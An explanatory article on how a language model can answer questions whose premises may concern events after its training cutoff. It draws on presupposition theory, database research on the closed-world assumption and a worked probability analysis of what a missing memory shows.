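# How language models should answer questions that assume events after their training cutoff

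## Why a false premise and a recent event can look the same to a language model

A language model learns from text that stops at some date, but people go on using the model for months or years afterwards and ask it about things that have happened since. Many of their questions assume that a particular event took place. If the training text doesn't mention the event, the user may be mistaken, or the event may have happened after the text ends. The right reply depends on how strongly the missing record suggests that the event didn't happen, and on whether denying a real event would do more harm than accepting a false one.

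### What a question takes for granted

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Why did the minister resign?" The user assumes that the minister resigned and asks only for the reason. Linguists and philosophers call this kind of assumption a presupposition, or more plainly a premise. A question has a direct answer only if its presupposition is true. If the minister never resigned, no reply of the form "because of the budget" can be true. A question whose presupposition is false is a false-premise question.

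The standard test for a presupposition is to deny the sentence and see which assumptions remain. Someone who says "The minister resigned" asserts the resignation, and someone who says "The minister did not resign" denies it. Both speakers presuppose that there is a minister. A possible answer to the user's question is "It was over the budget that the minister resigned." Someone who denies this by saying "It was not over the budget that the minister resigned" rejects the budget as the cause but still assumes that the minister resigned. Both of these speakers therefore presuppose the resignation, just as the user does in asking why it happened.

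| Sentence | What the speaker does with the resignation |
|---|---|
| "The minister resigned." | Asserts it |
| "The minister did not resign." | Denies it |
| "Did the minister resign?" | Asks about it |
| "It was over the budget that the minister resigned." | Takes it for granted |
| "It was not over the budget that the minister resigned." | Takes it for granted |
| "Why did the minister resign?" | Takes it for granted |
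| "Why didn't the minister resign?" | Takes for granted that it did not happen |

The last row shows why the test denies the answer instead of adding "not" to the question. Adding "not" to a why-question produces a different question with the opposite premise.

A listener who doubts the statement "She resigned" can reply "No, she didn't", but "no" doesn't answer the question "Why did she resign?" To object, the listener has to interrupt the exchange and talk about the premise. People often silently accept the premise instead, which linguists call accommodation. A language model faces the same choice. Any direct answer it gives, even a hedged one such as "probably over the budget", commits it to the claim that she resigned.

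### Where a model's knowledge stops

A model's training cutoff is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data contains nothing. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff of a model released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic also says there that it will not retire the model before 1 September 2027. The newest text in the model's training data was about two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old when the model is retired. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), but the weights of 5.1 stay the same. The vast majority of providers likewise leave a version's weights unchanged after release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

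If the minister resigns in October 2026, her resignation is a post-cutoff event for Fable 5.1 and will remain one for as long as anyone uses that model, no matter how many newspapers report it.

Events shortly before the cutoff are less clear-cut, because a model's knowledge often becomes too thin to rely on before its stated cutoff. The date when this happens is the effective cutoff, and Anthropic publishes roughly this date as the "reliable knowledge cutoff". For Fable 5.1, the stated and reliable cutoffs are the same. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, they are five months apart. Anthropic gives February 2025 as its reliable knowledge cutoff, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the model, probably explains part of the gap. The public web text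 in the training data went up to February 2025, and the rest came from sources that probably contain little news about ministers, such as private third-party data and the output of data-labelling services.

Even public web text is older than its date suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles over seven years and measured which month's versions a model predicted best. They called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, a narrower use of the term. The RedPajama models best matched the 2019 versions, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New releases of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers train on, contain a lot of old text. The software meant to remove duplicate documents also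 misses near-copies, so old versions of an article accumulate and outnumber the latest one.

Cheng and colleagues' method is a poor way to find out where training data ends. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tried it on 13 models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, and it missed by 2.7 years on average. But Cheng and colleagues also searched the training data and counted the article versions in it, so the predictions are not their only evidence that old text outweighs new text. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found signs of this when they counted how often each year followed the word "In" in the training text of OLMo2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

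A model may also be unable to recall an event that was in its training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models trained on historical writing, allows for this possibility.

For these reasons, a model's stated cutoff only approximates where its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one OpenAI model's reliable knowledge ended nearly a year before its declared cutoff, and that the model, when asked, gave a date about two years earlier still. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in the other direction, a model whose knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

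### What a system prompt and a web search add

A model's weights don't keep track of the date, so the model has today's date only if someone supplies it. This usually happens in the system prompt, text that the developer puts before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *system prompts* documentation page, the Claude apps give the model the current date this way at the start of every conversation. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, according to the same page. Whoever writes that software decides whether to supply the date.

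A model that isn't given the date tends to treat the end of its training data as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed this with two tests. They asked models what year it was, and they had them continue fragments such as "In 1960 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" shows whether the model treats that year as past. After models had been trained to act as assistants, their responses on both tests placed the present within a year of the training cutoff. Writing a different date into the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tense in 1.7%.

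These were small open models, and completing a sentence fragment is very different from answering a question about a minister. Still, the result suggests that including the date in the prompt may help less than one would hope. A model could correctly give the date as November 2026 and still write as if nothing had happened since June.

A system prompt can include recent news as well as the date. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May 2026. In June, Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the company's page for that model's prompt, includes a short notice that describes these events and states that the model knows of them "only from this notice". Without the notice, the question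 "Why did Anthropic suspend Fable 5?" would look much like a prank even though its premise is true, because the model would have no record of the product or its suspension.

A developer can write such notices for a handful of events but could hardly write one for every cabinet reshuffle. Web search covers far more events. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds the pages it finds to the text the model works from, so the model can check a claim about last week's resignation against news reports. However, users of the Claude apps can switch search off, and Anthropic's *Models overview* says that an organisation's administrator can disable it. A search can also find nothing because the query was bad or the reports are only an hour old, so an empty result does not show that the event didn't happen.

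### Two autumns, one set of weights

A minister might resign on 20 October 2026, or she might stay in office while a user hears a false rumour that she resigned. Fable 5.1's training text stopped in June, so it contains no record of a resignation in either case, and the model's weights are the same. If the user asks the same question in November with search switched off, the model receives the same input in both cases and gives the same reply, or the same range of replies with the same probabilities. Neither better memory nor more careful reasoning would help, because nothing available to the model differs between the two cases.

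A little probability makes this exact. Write *r* for the chance that the model would recall the event if it had happened, and assume for simplicity that the model never "recalls" a resignation that did not occur. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds that it happened, given no record = odds before looking × (1 − *r*)

For an event after the training cutoff, *r* is zero, so the missing record does not change the odds.

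If a model has no record of an older event, that can be strong evidence that the event didn't happen. Suppose a user asks why the minister resigned in March 2024, and a model with a cutoff in June 2026 would recall a resignation like that 95 times in 100. (The figures are invented.) The missing record then cuts the odds that the minister resigned to a twentieth of what they were. If the supposed resignation dates from May 2026, when the training text was already thinning out, the model might recall it only 40 times in 100, and the odds keep 60% of their value. A model that treats a missing record as disproof in both cases is making what database researchers call the closed-world assumption, that whatever is not recorded is false. This assumption suits a complete list of employees, but not training text that covers the last months before the cutoff thinly and nothing after it.

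Users rarely put a date in the question. "Why did the minister resign?" could refer to last year or to this morning. If the model has no record of a resignation, that is evidence against one last year but not against one this morning. People also tend to ask about news while it is fresh, so the question is often more likely to be about a recent event.

The model's training text may describe the woman as minister hundreds of times in the present tense. Those sentences are not evidence against a resignation in October, even though "she is the minister" looks like a flat contradiction of "she resigned". Each was true when it was written, and the latest dates from June, so they establish only that she held the office then, which she had to do before she could resign from it. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic allows for this by using current officeholders as its example of information that may have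 gone out of date.

A model can tell that a premise is false if it contradicts a well-documented fact that later events can't change. For example, if a user asks why the previous minister resigned in 2019, and the training text amply reports that he died in office that year, nothing that happened after the cutoff can make the premise true. But who holds an office, what something costs and which version of a product is the newest can all change after the cutoff, so a premise that contradicts what the model remembers about them may still be true.

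### Four replies and two errors

A model that is asked the minister question and finds no record of a resignation can reply in four basic ways. The table gives an invented example of each, for a model with a June 2026 cutoff, and shows how each reply would turn out in the two versions of autumn.

| Reply | Sample sentence | If she resigned in October | If she did not resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "She resigned over the budget dispute." | Right about the premise, guessing at the reason | Wrongful acceptance |
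| Conditional answer | "If she has resigned, the budget dispute is a likely reason, since it had split the cabinet by June." | Neither error | Neither error |
| Flagging without an answer | "My information ends in June 2026, so I can't verify that she has resigned." | Neither error | Neither error |
| Rejection | "She has not resigned. She is still the minister." | Wrongful rejection | Correct, but by luck |

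Wrongful acceptance means answering as if a false premise were true. The chatbot confirms a rumour and makes up a reason for it. Wrongful rejection means rejecting a true premise, such as when the chatbot tells a user who read an accurate report this morning that the event never happened.

The plain answer has a weakness even when the premise is true. A model with no record of the resignation has no record of the reasons for it either, so any reason it gives is a guess stated as fact. The conditional answer contains the same guess but labels it as one, without affirming or denying that she resigned. Flagging means saying that the model can't verify the premise. It can stand alone, as in the table, or come before a conditional answer, as in "I can't verify that she has resigned, but if she has, the budget dispute is a likely reason." On its own, flagging is a form of abstention, which means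 declining to give a direct answer for any reason.

"There is no record of the minister resigning" is literally a statement about records, and a model could use it to flag that it can't confirm the resignation. But most users would take it to mean that she did not resign. They would be much less likely to read "I have no record of it, and my information ends in June" that way.

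## What linguistics and database research say about answering a doubtful premise

Philosophers debated false presuppositions, and linguists later worked out how listeners deal with premises that are new to them. By the late 1970s, database researchers had to decide how a computer should reply when a question contains a mistaken assumption. Much of this work applies to language models, but parts of it assume that the answerer has complete or current knowledge.

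### Why a false premise leaves no direct answer

The standard example is the statement "The king of France is wise", made when France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that such a statement is false, because part of what the speaker claims is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). In his view, the speaker takes for granted that France has a king and claims only that he is wise, so if there is no king, the claim is neither true nor false. Strawson accepted that the speaker implies there is a king, but only in "a very special and odd sense of 'imply'" (quoted in Cohen's 2008 teaching notes).

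Strawson also wrote that if a stranger seriously told you that the king of France is wise, you would probably not reply "That's false". You would tell him he is mistaken in thinking that France has a king. You can correct him because you know that France is a republic. A model with no information about October can't correct a user in the same way when the user asks why the minister resigned.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) turns Strawson's idea into a definition: sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever A is either true or false. For example, "It was over the budget that the minister resigned" is true if she resigned over the budget, false if she resigned over something else, and neither if she never resigned.

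If the minister never resigned, neither Russell nor Strawson would call the reply "because of the budget" true. Russell would call it false, and Strawson would say it has no truth value, though he conceded in 1964 that some statements about a nonexistent king do seem plainly false, such as that he visited an exhibition yesterday. Their disagreement doesn't matter for the user's why-question, because a false answer is no more useful to the user than one without a truth value.

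By the same logic, a conditional answer avoids the problem. Suppose the model replies, "If the minister has resigned, it was over the budget that she resigned." The part after the comma presupposes the resignation, but the whole sentence does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains this with the Strong Kleene rules, under which a compound sentence has a truth value whenever the parts that have truth values are enough to determine it. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So if the minister has not resigned, the second part has no truth value, but the false condition makes the whole sentence true. Because the sentence can be true without a resignation, it does not presuppose one.

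Under these rules, "If she has resigned, it was over her love of sailing" is also true if she is still in office. The rules establish only that the model has not committed itself to the premise. Whether its guess is worth anything depends on the information it has about the minister up to June. The rules also make wrong predictions about some other sentences. Most people who hear "If the knave stole the tarts, then there was trouble" take the speaker to assume that there is a knave, but the rules predict a much odder assumption, that there is a knave if there was no trouble.

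A conditional answer has to make the resignation itself the condition. "If it was over the budget that she resigned, her deputy will probably go too" begins with "if" but still assumes that she resigned. "Presumably it was over the budget that she resigned" makes the same assumption.

A model has to be just as careful when rejecting the premise. A user who reads "She did not resign over the budget" will probably conclude that she resigned over something else. To reject the premise, the model has to add "because she did not resign at all."

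### How a listener comes to accept a new premise

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from sentences to the people who use them. People in a conversation share a common ground, which is everything they mutually take for granted. In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, the linguist Kai von Fintel (2006) describes the common ground as leaving open a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things might be that are consistent with what the conversation has settled. When the listeners accept an assertion, they discard the worlds in which it is false.

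A speaker who says "It was over the budget that the minister resigned" is distinguishing possible worlds by why she resigned. That distinction doesn't apply to worlds in which she is still in office, so listeners must have ruled those out before they can add the claim to the common ground.

Ordinary conversation often seems to break this rule. In Stalnaker's 1974 example, a woman asks a man she has just met whether he is going to lunch, and he replies, "No, I've got to pick up my sister." Nobody had mentioned a sister, but the woman isn't puzzled, and she now knows that he has one. Linguists call this an informative presupposition, because the speaker tells the listener something by taking it for granted. Von Fintel reports that some critics, including Noel Burton-Roberts and Christopher Gauker, thought such cases refuted the common-ground theory.

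The theory's defenders answer by appealing to accommodation, a term David Lewis introduced in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). According to Lewis's rule, if someone says something that requires a presupposition the participants don't yet share, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. This changes only the common ground, which the participants themselves control. Von Fintel quotes the philosopher Richmond Thomason's observation that acting as if a tyre isn't flat won't repair it. Similarly, a user and a chatbot can agree to talk as though the minister resigned, but their agreement doesn't affect whether she did.

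Von Fintel also explains why the man with the sister breaks no rule. The common ground has to contain the presupposition only by the time the listeners add the assertion, which is after he starts to speak. The word "I" works the same way, since listeners can't tell whom it refers to until someone says it, and the act of saying it shows them who the speaker is.

In another of Stalnaker's examples, Phoebe tells her colleagues that she can't come to a meeting because "I have to pick up my cat at the veterinarian." They didn't know that she has a cat, and she knows this. They work out that her remark makes sense only if everyone takes it for granted that she has one, and that the only obstacle is that they haven't done so yet. They have no reason to refuse, so they accept that she has a cat and then that she has to pick it up.

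They could still refuse. Von Fintel gives two kinds of circumstances in which listeners go along with a new premise:

- They have no opinion on whether it is true, they assume that the speaker knows, and they trust the speaker.
- The premise doesn't matter to them, and they would rather keep the conversation going than challenge it.

von Fintel (2000), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation?*, gives an example in which the listener has good reason to object. A daughter says to her father, "I forgot to tell you that my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle." He didn't know that she was engaged. She has slipped an important piece of news into a subordinate role, where he might be expected to let it pass. Von Fintel concludes that a speaker may take something for granted as long as she assumes that the listener won't want to dispute it.

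Linguists use the phrase "Hey, wait a minute" to test whether a speaker took something for granted, since it fits naturally when the listener is objecting to such an assumption. Suppose a woman tells her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. His natural reply is "Hey, wait a minute. I didn't know that you had a fiancé." Kissine and Pantazi (2017), in *Pragmatic accommodation*, contrast this with "Hey, wait a minute. I didn't know that you were moving to Seattle", which sounds wrong because the move is what she set out to tell him.

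Listeners don't always object to important premises. In 1973 an official bulletin at MIT announced, "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to commencement exercises." The bulletin expressed regret out of courtesy, and readers learned from the presupposition that children could not attend. Kissine and Pantazi use this example to argue against the idea that people accept presupposed information only when it is minor or uncontroversial. Presumably most parents believed the notice because the university decides who may attend.

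Sometimes a listener can't accommodate even if she wants to. If someone says out of the blue, "John is having dinner in New York, too," the listener can accept that someone else is dining there, but she can't tell whom the speaker means. Similarly, if a user asks, "Why did she resign as well?", a model that doesn't know who else resigned would have to ask.

### When the user lives after the cutoff

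In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 with search switched off seems to fit von Fintel's first set of circumstances. Its training text ends in June, so it should have no firm opinion about an October resignation. The user has lived through the months since and may well have read about one. She is usually a better source than the model on whether something happened last month. This is a good reason not to contradict her, but not enough to justify accepting her premise without comment.

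The man in the sister example can hardly be wrong about having a sister, whereas most users know about ministers from headlines, friends or social media. Phoebe's colleagues could take her word that she has a cat, but might want a second source if she repeated a rumour about the government.

People ask chatbots about news they are unsure of, so the user may also be treating the model as that second source. If the model accommodates the resignation without comment and attributes it to the budget, the user gets her own assumption back with a reason attached, which can look like independent confirmation.

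Phoebe knew that her colleagues hadn't heard about the cat, but a user who saw the resignation on every front page may assume that the model already has this information. She has no reason to mention a date or a source unless the model's answer gives its training cutoff.

A model can accept a premise without comment when little depends on it. If a user writes, "My boss, the minister, resigned yesterday. Can you help me with a farewell card?", she probably knows whether her own boss resigned, and the model can write a decent card without checking. It doesn't need to delay the card with a note about its training cutoff. The question "Why did the minister resign?" is different because every direct answer assumes that the minister resigned.

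The model may also have a strong impression that she is still the minister. Von Fintel says that accommodation is unlikely when everyone in the conversation thinks a premise is false and believes that everyone else does too. The model's impression is based on the cabinet in June, and a user in November may not share it, so this condition is not met.

Surprise is also a poor guide here. *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, by Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron, notes that people have been known since Lewis's paper to resist accommodating controversial or surprising information. This caution makes sense for someone who follows the news, because she would probably have heard if the minister had gone. A model can't reason this way about events after its cutoff, because it wouldn't have heard of any of them.

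Some kinds of surprise are still a useful reason to doubt a premise. Kissine and Pantazi imagine a colleague who arrives late and says, "I'm awfully sorry, my camel wouldn't wake up this morning." A listener would accept an excuse about a car without a thought but would doubt this one, because very few university staff keep camels. A few months of new events won't change that. A model has equally good reason to doubt that a minister moved her office to the Moon when a user asks why she did.

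Von Fintel discusses another situation that resembles the model's, in which a person joins a conversation already in progress. The newcomer can ask the others to bring her up to date, or join in and work with hypotheses about what they have been saying. Similarly, a model can ask where the user read about the resignation, or give a conditional answer.

Stalnaker's theory allows the conditional answer because he treats acceptance as weaker than belief. As Kissine and Pantazi point out, people can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it. But if the model accepts a premise without saying so, the user can't tell that it is only assuming the premise. A phrase like "if she has resigned" makes this clear.

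### When "none" is true and still misleads

Database researchers met a similar problem when they built systems that let people type questions in English. S. Jerrold Kaplan described it in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982). Suppose a user asks which students failed CIS500 in spring 1977, but the department did not offer the course that term. A simple system finds no matching students and replies "None".

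That reply is true, but the user will probably conclude that everyone passed. If she then asks how many students passed, the system will reply "Zero", and she might suspect only then that something is wrong. Kaplan proposed that the system instead give a corrective reply, telling her at once that the department did not offer CIS500 that term.

To do this, his program, CO-OP, split the question into smaller ones. When the full search found nothing, it searched for the parts, such as a CIS500 course in spring 1977. If one of these searches also found nothing, the program reported the missing part instead of replying "None". It needed no special knowledge about universities, because it could identify the missing part from the user's wording and the database.

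In Kaplan's example, unlike the minister question, "none" is a true direct answer, so the existence of the course is not a presupposition in Strawson's sense. Kaplan called it a presumption, meaning something that must be true for the question to have more than one possible direct answer. If there was no course, "none" is the only possible answer, and a user who knew this would have had no reason to ask. If the minister never resigned, "Why did she resign?" has no true direct answer, so the case for pointing out the false premise is even stronger.

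A language model can mislead in the way Kaplan described. If a user asks in November which ministers resigned over the October budget, the model might answer "None that I know of." The user could easily conclude that the budget passed without resignations, when the model has no information about an October budget. A more cooperative reply would be "My information ends in June, so I don't know about an October budget or any resignations over it."

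Kaplan's correction can be wrong if the records are out of date. Suppose the registrar last updated the database in the summer of 1977, and the user asks about CIS500 that autumn. The program would run the same search, find the same gap and report that the department did not offer the course, even if the course was running.

### The closed-world assumption

Raymond Reiter analysed the rule behind this mistake in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). The example of an invented university shows why anyone would use the rule.

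1. The registrar's database lists which students take which courses. With 1,000 students and 200 courses, there are 200,000 possible pairs. If every student takes four courses, 4,000 of these pairs are real enrolments.
2. The registrar enters the 4,000 enrolments and leaves out the other 196,000 pairs. It would be a waste of effort to record every course that each student does not take.
3. Someone asks whether Carla takes French. The system searches for the enrolment, applies any rules it has for deriving further facts, and finds nothing.
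4. Ordinary logic does not let the system conclude that she doesn't take French. It has failed to prove that she does, which is not a proof that she doesn't. A system that stops here makes the open-world assumption and replies "Unknown".
5. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats every basic fact that it can't derive as false. It replies "No".

In symbols, if *P* is a basic fact such as "Carla takes French", the closed-world rule is:

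if *P* does not follow from the database, conclude not-*P*

The rule is safe if the database is complete for facts of this kind, meaning that *P* follows from the database whenever *P* is true. Then, if *P* does not follow, *P* is not true, as the rule concludes. But if the registrar forgets to record a single enrolment, the rule will declare that enrolment false. A correction based on missing records is therefore sound only where the records are complete. In the Bayes calculation above, completeness corresponds to a recall chance *r* of 1, which reduces the odds that the event happened to zero.

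Reiter also found that the rule can produce a contradiction. Suppose the only record is a report that either the finance minister or the foreign minister resigned. The database doesn't establish that the finance minister resigned, so under the rule we conclude that he didn't. We conclude the same about the foreign minister, and the two conclusions together contradict the report. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a Horn database, which excludes "either-or" facts of this kind. News text can contain such facts, since reporters often know that something happened before they know who was involved.

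Records can be complete for one period and empty for another, so the right conclusion depends on the date in question.

| Question | What the records cover | What a missing record supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the department offer CIS500 in spring 1977?" | Every course that term | "No" |
| "Did the department offer CIS500 in autumn 1977?" | Nothing after the summer | No conclusion |
| "Did the minister resign in March 2024?" | Most resignations at the time, but perhaps not all | "Probably not" |
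| "Did the minister resign in October 2026?" | Nothing after June 2026 | No conclusion |

The registrar knows when she last updated the database and can limit the rule to earlier terms. This is harder for a model, because nobody has checked which parts of its training text are complete.

A model can still use part of Kaplan's method by identifying which part of the question it has no information about and telling the user. But it has to drop the step from "I found no such course" to "There was no such course". When a model rejects a premise because of something it knows, such as a previous minister's death in office, it doesn't need the closed-world assumption.

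### Does easy acceptance let falsehoods in?

A critic could reply that this is too generous to the user. People already accept false premises readily, and a model that never denies what it can't confirm might help spread them.

There is evidence that people can come to believe a question's false premise. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a short film of a car accident and then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, though the film had no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen one, against 2.7% of those whose question had not mentioned a barn. On Stalnaker's account, listeners choose to accommodate a premise and need not believe what they accept. Kissine and Pantazi see a challenge to this account in the research that Loftus began, which suggests that people accommodate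 almost automatically and that this changes their beliefs for a long time.

This counts strongly against a plain answer to the minister question. A user who half-believes a rumour and then reads a confident account of the budget dispute may become sure that the minister resigned. But this doesn't mean the model should tell the user that the minister is still in office.

A listener can object to a premise without denying it. In a Stanford course handout, Potts gives two ways of objecting to "Sam quit smoking", which presupposes that Sam used to smoke. A listener can say, "Hey, wait a minute: I didn't know that Sam smoked!" or "Just a second: Sam never smoked!" To give the first reply truthfully, the listener only has to recognize that he didn't know, but the second requires him to be right about Sam's whole past.

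A model can always flag an October resignation it can't confirm by saying the equivalent of "I didn't know that." The user learns that the model has not confirmed her premise and that she should check it elsewhere. If the model denies the resignation, it makes a claim about October without evidence, and a user who trusts it may discard an accurate news report.

Flagging a doubtful premise may not undo all the harm it does. Nobody challenged the question about the barn in Loftus's experiment, so we can't tell from her result how much a short warning would have helped. A conditional answer also repeats the premise, and a careless reader may remember the budget dispute but forget that the answer only assumed it.

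A model can't flag every premise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry opens with the sentence "As we wrote this, we presupposed that readers would understand English," and then shows that this sentence also presupposes that it was written at some time, that more than one person wrote it and that at least two people would read it. A chatbot that questioned assumptions like these would never get to an answer. It makes more sense to object when the answer depends on the premise and the model has no good way of knowing whether the premise is true, as with the minister's resignation in October.

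## When to answer conditionally, flag or reject: a worked decision analysis

A small calculation can help a model decide whether to flag a doubtful premise, reject it or answer conditionally. The penalties and starting probabilities are invented for illustration, but the calculation shows which factors should and should not change the model's reply.

### Could time have made the premise true?

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions on which models should abstain, has one group for questions with a false premise and another for "stale" questions about events after a model's training. The groups can overlap, and a model often can't determine which one "Why did the minister resign?" belongs to. But it can usually determine whether the premise could have become true after its training.

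| Kind of premise | Example, asked in November 2026 | What a memory that ends in June 2026 can show |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible or timelessly false | "Why did the minister resign on 31 September?" | The premise is false, whatever has happened since June |
| Event dated before the cutoff | "Why did the minister resign in March 2024?" | A missing record is strong evidence against the event if the model would probably remember it |
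| Changeable state of affairs | "Why is the new minister cutting spending?" | A contrary memory shows only how things stood in June |
| Scheduled event | "Who won the October election?" | A record of the schedule makes the election likely, and a missing result shows nothing |
| Event dated later than today | "Why did the minister resign in March 2027?" | Nothing; today's date shows that it has not happened yet |

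September has thirty days, so a model can reject the date in the first example without knowing what happened that autumn. It should reject only the date, because the user may have mistyped the day of a real resignation.

A model can sometimes refute a claim about an event it has never heard of. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged false claims about eight events it reported not knowing, and named the basis for each verdict. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, the model reported having enough general knowledge to refute 122 and no basis for judging 108. The paper's example of such knowledge is that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips. The researchers relied on the model's own reports and picked these claims from a larger pool, so the near-even split is weak evidence about false claims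 in general. Still, the test shows that "this is after my cutoff" is sometimes too weak a reply.

For an event dated before the cutoff, the model has to reason from the lack of any record of it, which philosophers call absence-based inference. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* examines what makes some of these inferences reliable, given that many count as fallacies. It starts from Sanford Goldberg's notion of epistemic coverage, which is roughly how well someone's sources would have reported a thing if it were true. The title of Goldberg's essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), sums up the reasoning.

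Most of the hard cases concern facts that can change. An unscheduled resignation in October, for example, changes who holds the office. Models seem to learn something about which facts can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) studied six models and found that confidence and internal representations differed consistently between changeable facts, such as who is president of a country, and unchanging ones.

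How far a model should trust an old fact depends on how long facts of that kind usually stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained small models to predict this duration and used the predictions to lower a question-answering system's confidence in facts that had probably expired since its training. They tested this on 322 questions whose answers depend on the date, 48% of which had different answers in 2018 and 2021. The adjustment reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 50–60% on two systems. It helps a system decide which old answers to withhold, though it can't supply the new ones.

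For simplicity, Zhang and Choi ignored the date when a fact became true, but for ministers this date can matter. Suppose ministers in some country usually last 24 months, and this one took office in September 2024. By November 2026 she would have served 26 months, so she may have left office even though only five months have passed since the model's cutoff.

A contrary memory can mislead a model even when its training text covers the change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which reorganized local units. With no date in the prompt, 12 of 16 models gave only the old units in 89–100% of their answers about changes they had learned. The paper suggests that one reason may be the amount of older text. A strong impression that she is still the minister may therefore reflect how often the training text mentions her in office, even if it also reports that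 she left.

For a scheduled event, the training data may include the plan but not the outcome. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) builds this distinction into its training method. An answer may state that an event was planned if people knew this before the cutoff, but it may not describe the event as having happened. If the training text gives 4 October as election day, a model answering in November can reasonably assume that the election took place, since few elections are cancelled. A question about who won therefore has a plausible premise, but the model lacks the answer and should say so: "The election was due on 4 October, but my information ends in June, so I don't know the result."

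The model needs today's date to recognize that an event is dated in the future. If the system prompt gives the date, the model can point out that March 2027 has not arrived and ask whether the user means a departure the minister has announced for that month. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model without the date tends to treat the end of its training data as the present. It may then reject a real resignation in October 2026 because it treats that month as still in the future.

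### How likely is the premise, given no record?

Suppose a model finds no record of the resignation. Before it checked its memory, there were three possibilities:

- *b* is the chance that she resigned before the cutoff.
- *a* is the chance that she resigned after the cutoff.
- *f* is the chance that she did not resign, so the premise is false.

These add up to 1. As before, *r* is the chance that the model would recall a resignation from before the cutoff, and the model never recalls one that did not occur.

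If she resigned before the cutoff, the model finds no record only when its memory fails, which has probability 1 − *r*. If she resigned after the cutoff, or never, it always finds none. The total chance of finding no record is therefore *b*(1 − *r*) + *a* + *f*. The premise is true in the part of this total that comes from *b* and *a*, which gives:

probability that the premise is true, given no record = (*b*(1 − *r*) + *a*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + *a* + *f*)

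Suppose a user gives no date, 90% of such questions have true premises, split evenly between events before and after the cutoff, and the model remembers 99% of the earlier events. Then *b* = 0.45, *a* = 0.45, *f* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.99. The top of the fraction is 0.0045 + 0.45 = 0.4545, the bottom is 0.5545, and the result is about 0.82. The missing record makes an earlier resignation very unlikely, but it is not evidence against a later one.

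If the user instead asks about March 2024, the resignation cannot have happened after the cutoff, so *b* = 0.90 and *a* = 0. The result is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 0.08. The premise was probable before and is now improbable only because the date changed, since the model's memory and the user's reliability are the same.

| Question | *b* | *a* | *f* | *r* | Probability that she resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
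| No date | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| March 2024, prominent minister | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| March 2024, less prominent minister | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| May 2026, just before the cutoff | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| October 2026, after the cutoff | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | any | 0.90 |

The two rows for March 2024 show how sensitive the result is to *r*. Even if a model remembers 95% of such resignations, there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that she resigned when it finds no record. Most users who ask such questions are right, so even a small share of forgotten events can be comparable to the number of false premises.

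The closed-world assumption amounts to setting *r* to 1 and *a* to 0, which would make the probability zero in every row.

### Why memory thins out before the cutoff

The row for May 2026 uses a much lower *r* because text about an event takes time to accumulate. Reporters cover a resignation for a few days, but columnists, historians and Wikipedia editors keep mentioning it for years. Training text that ends in June 2026 contains more than two years of references to a resignation in March 2024, but only a few weeks of references to one in May 2026.

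The way developers collect text may make this worse. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that every model's performance fell faster from around September 2021. It suggests this happened because many widely used training collections over-represent earlier years, and because more websites blocked web crawlers after ChatGPT became popular.

Other evidence suggests that the drop can be sharp and late. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on *New York Times* articles and found that their predictions became worse in early 2020, when the last web crawl in the models' training data ended. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) extracted a large number of facts from GPT-4o-mini and counted the years mentioned in them. The counts rose steadily to 549 for 2023, then fell to 75 for 2024, in line with the model's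 stated cutoff.

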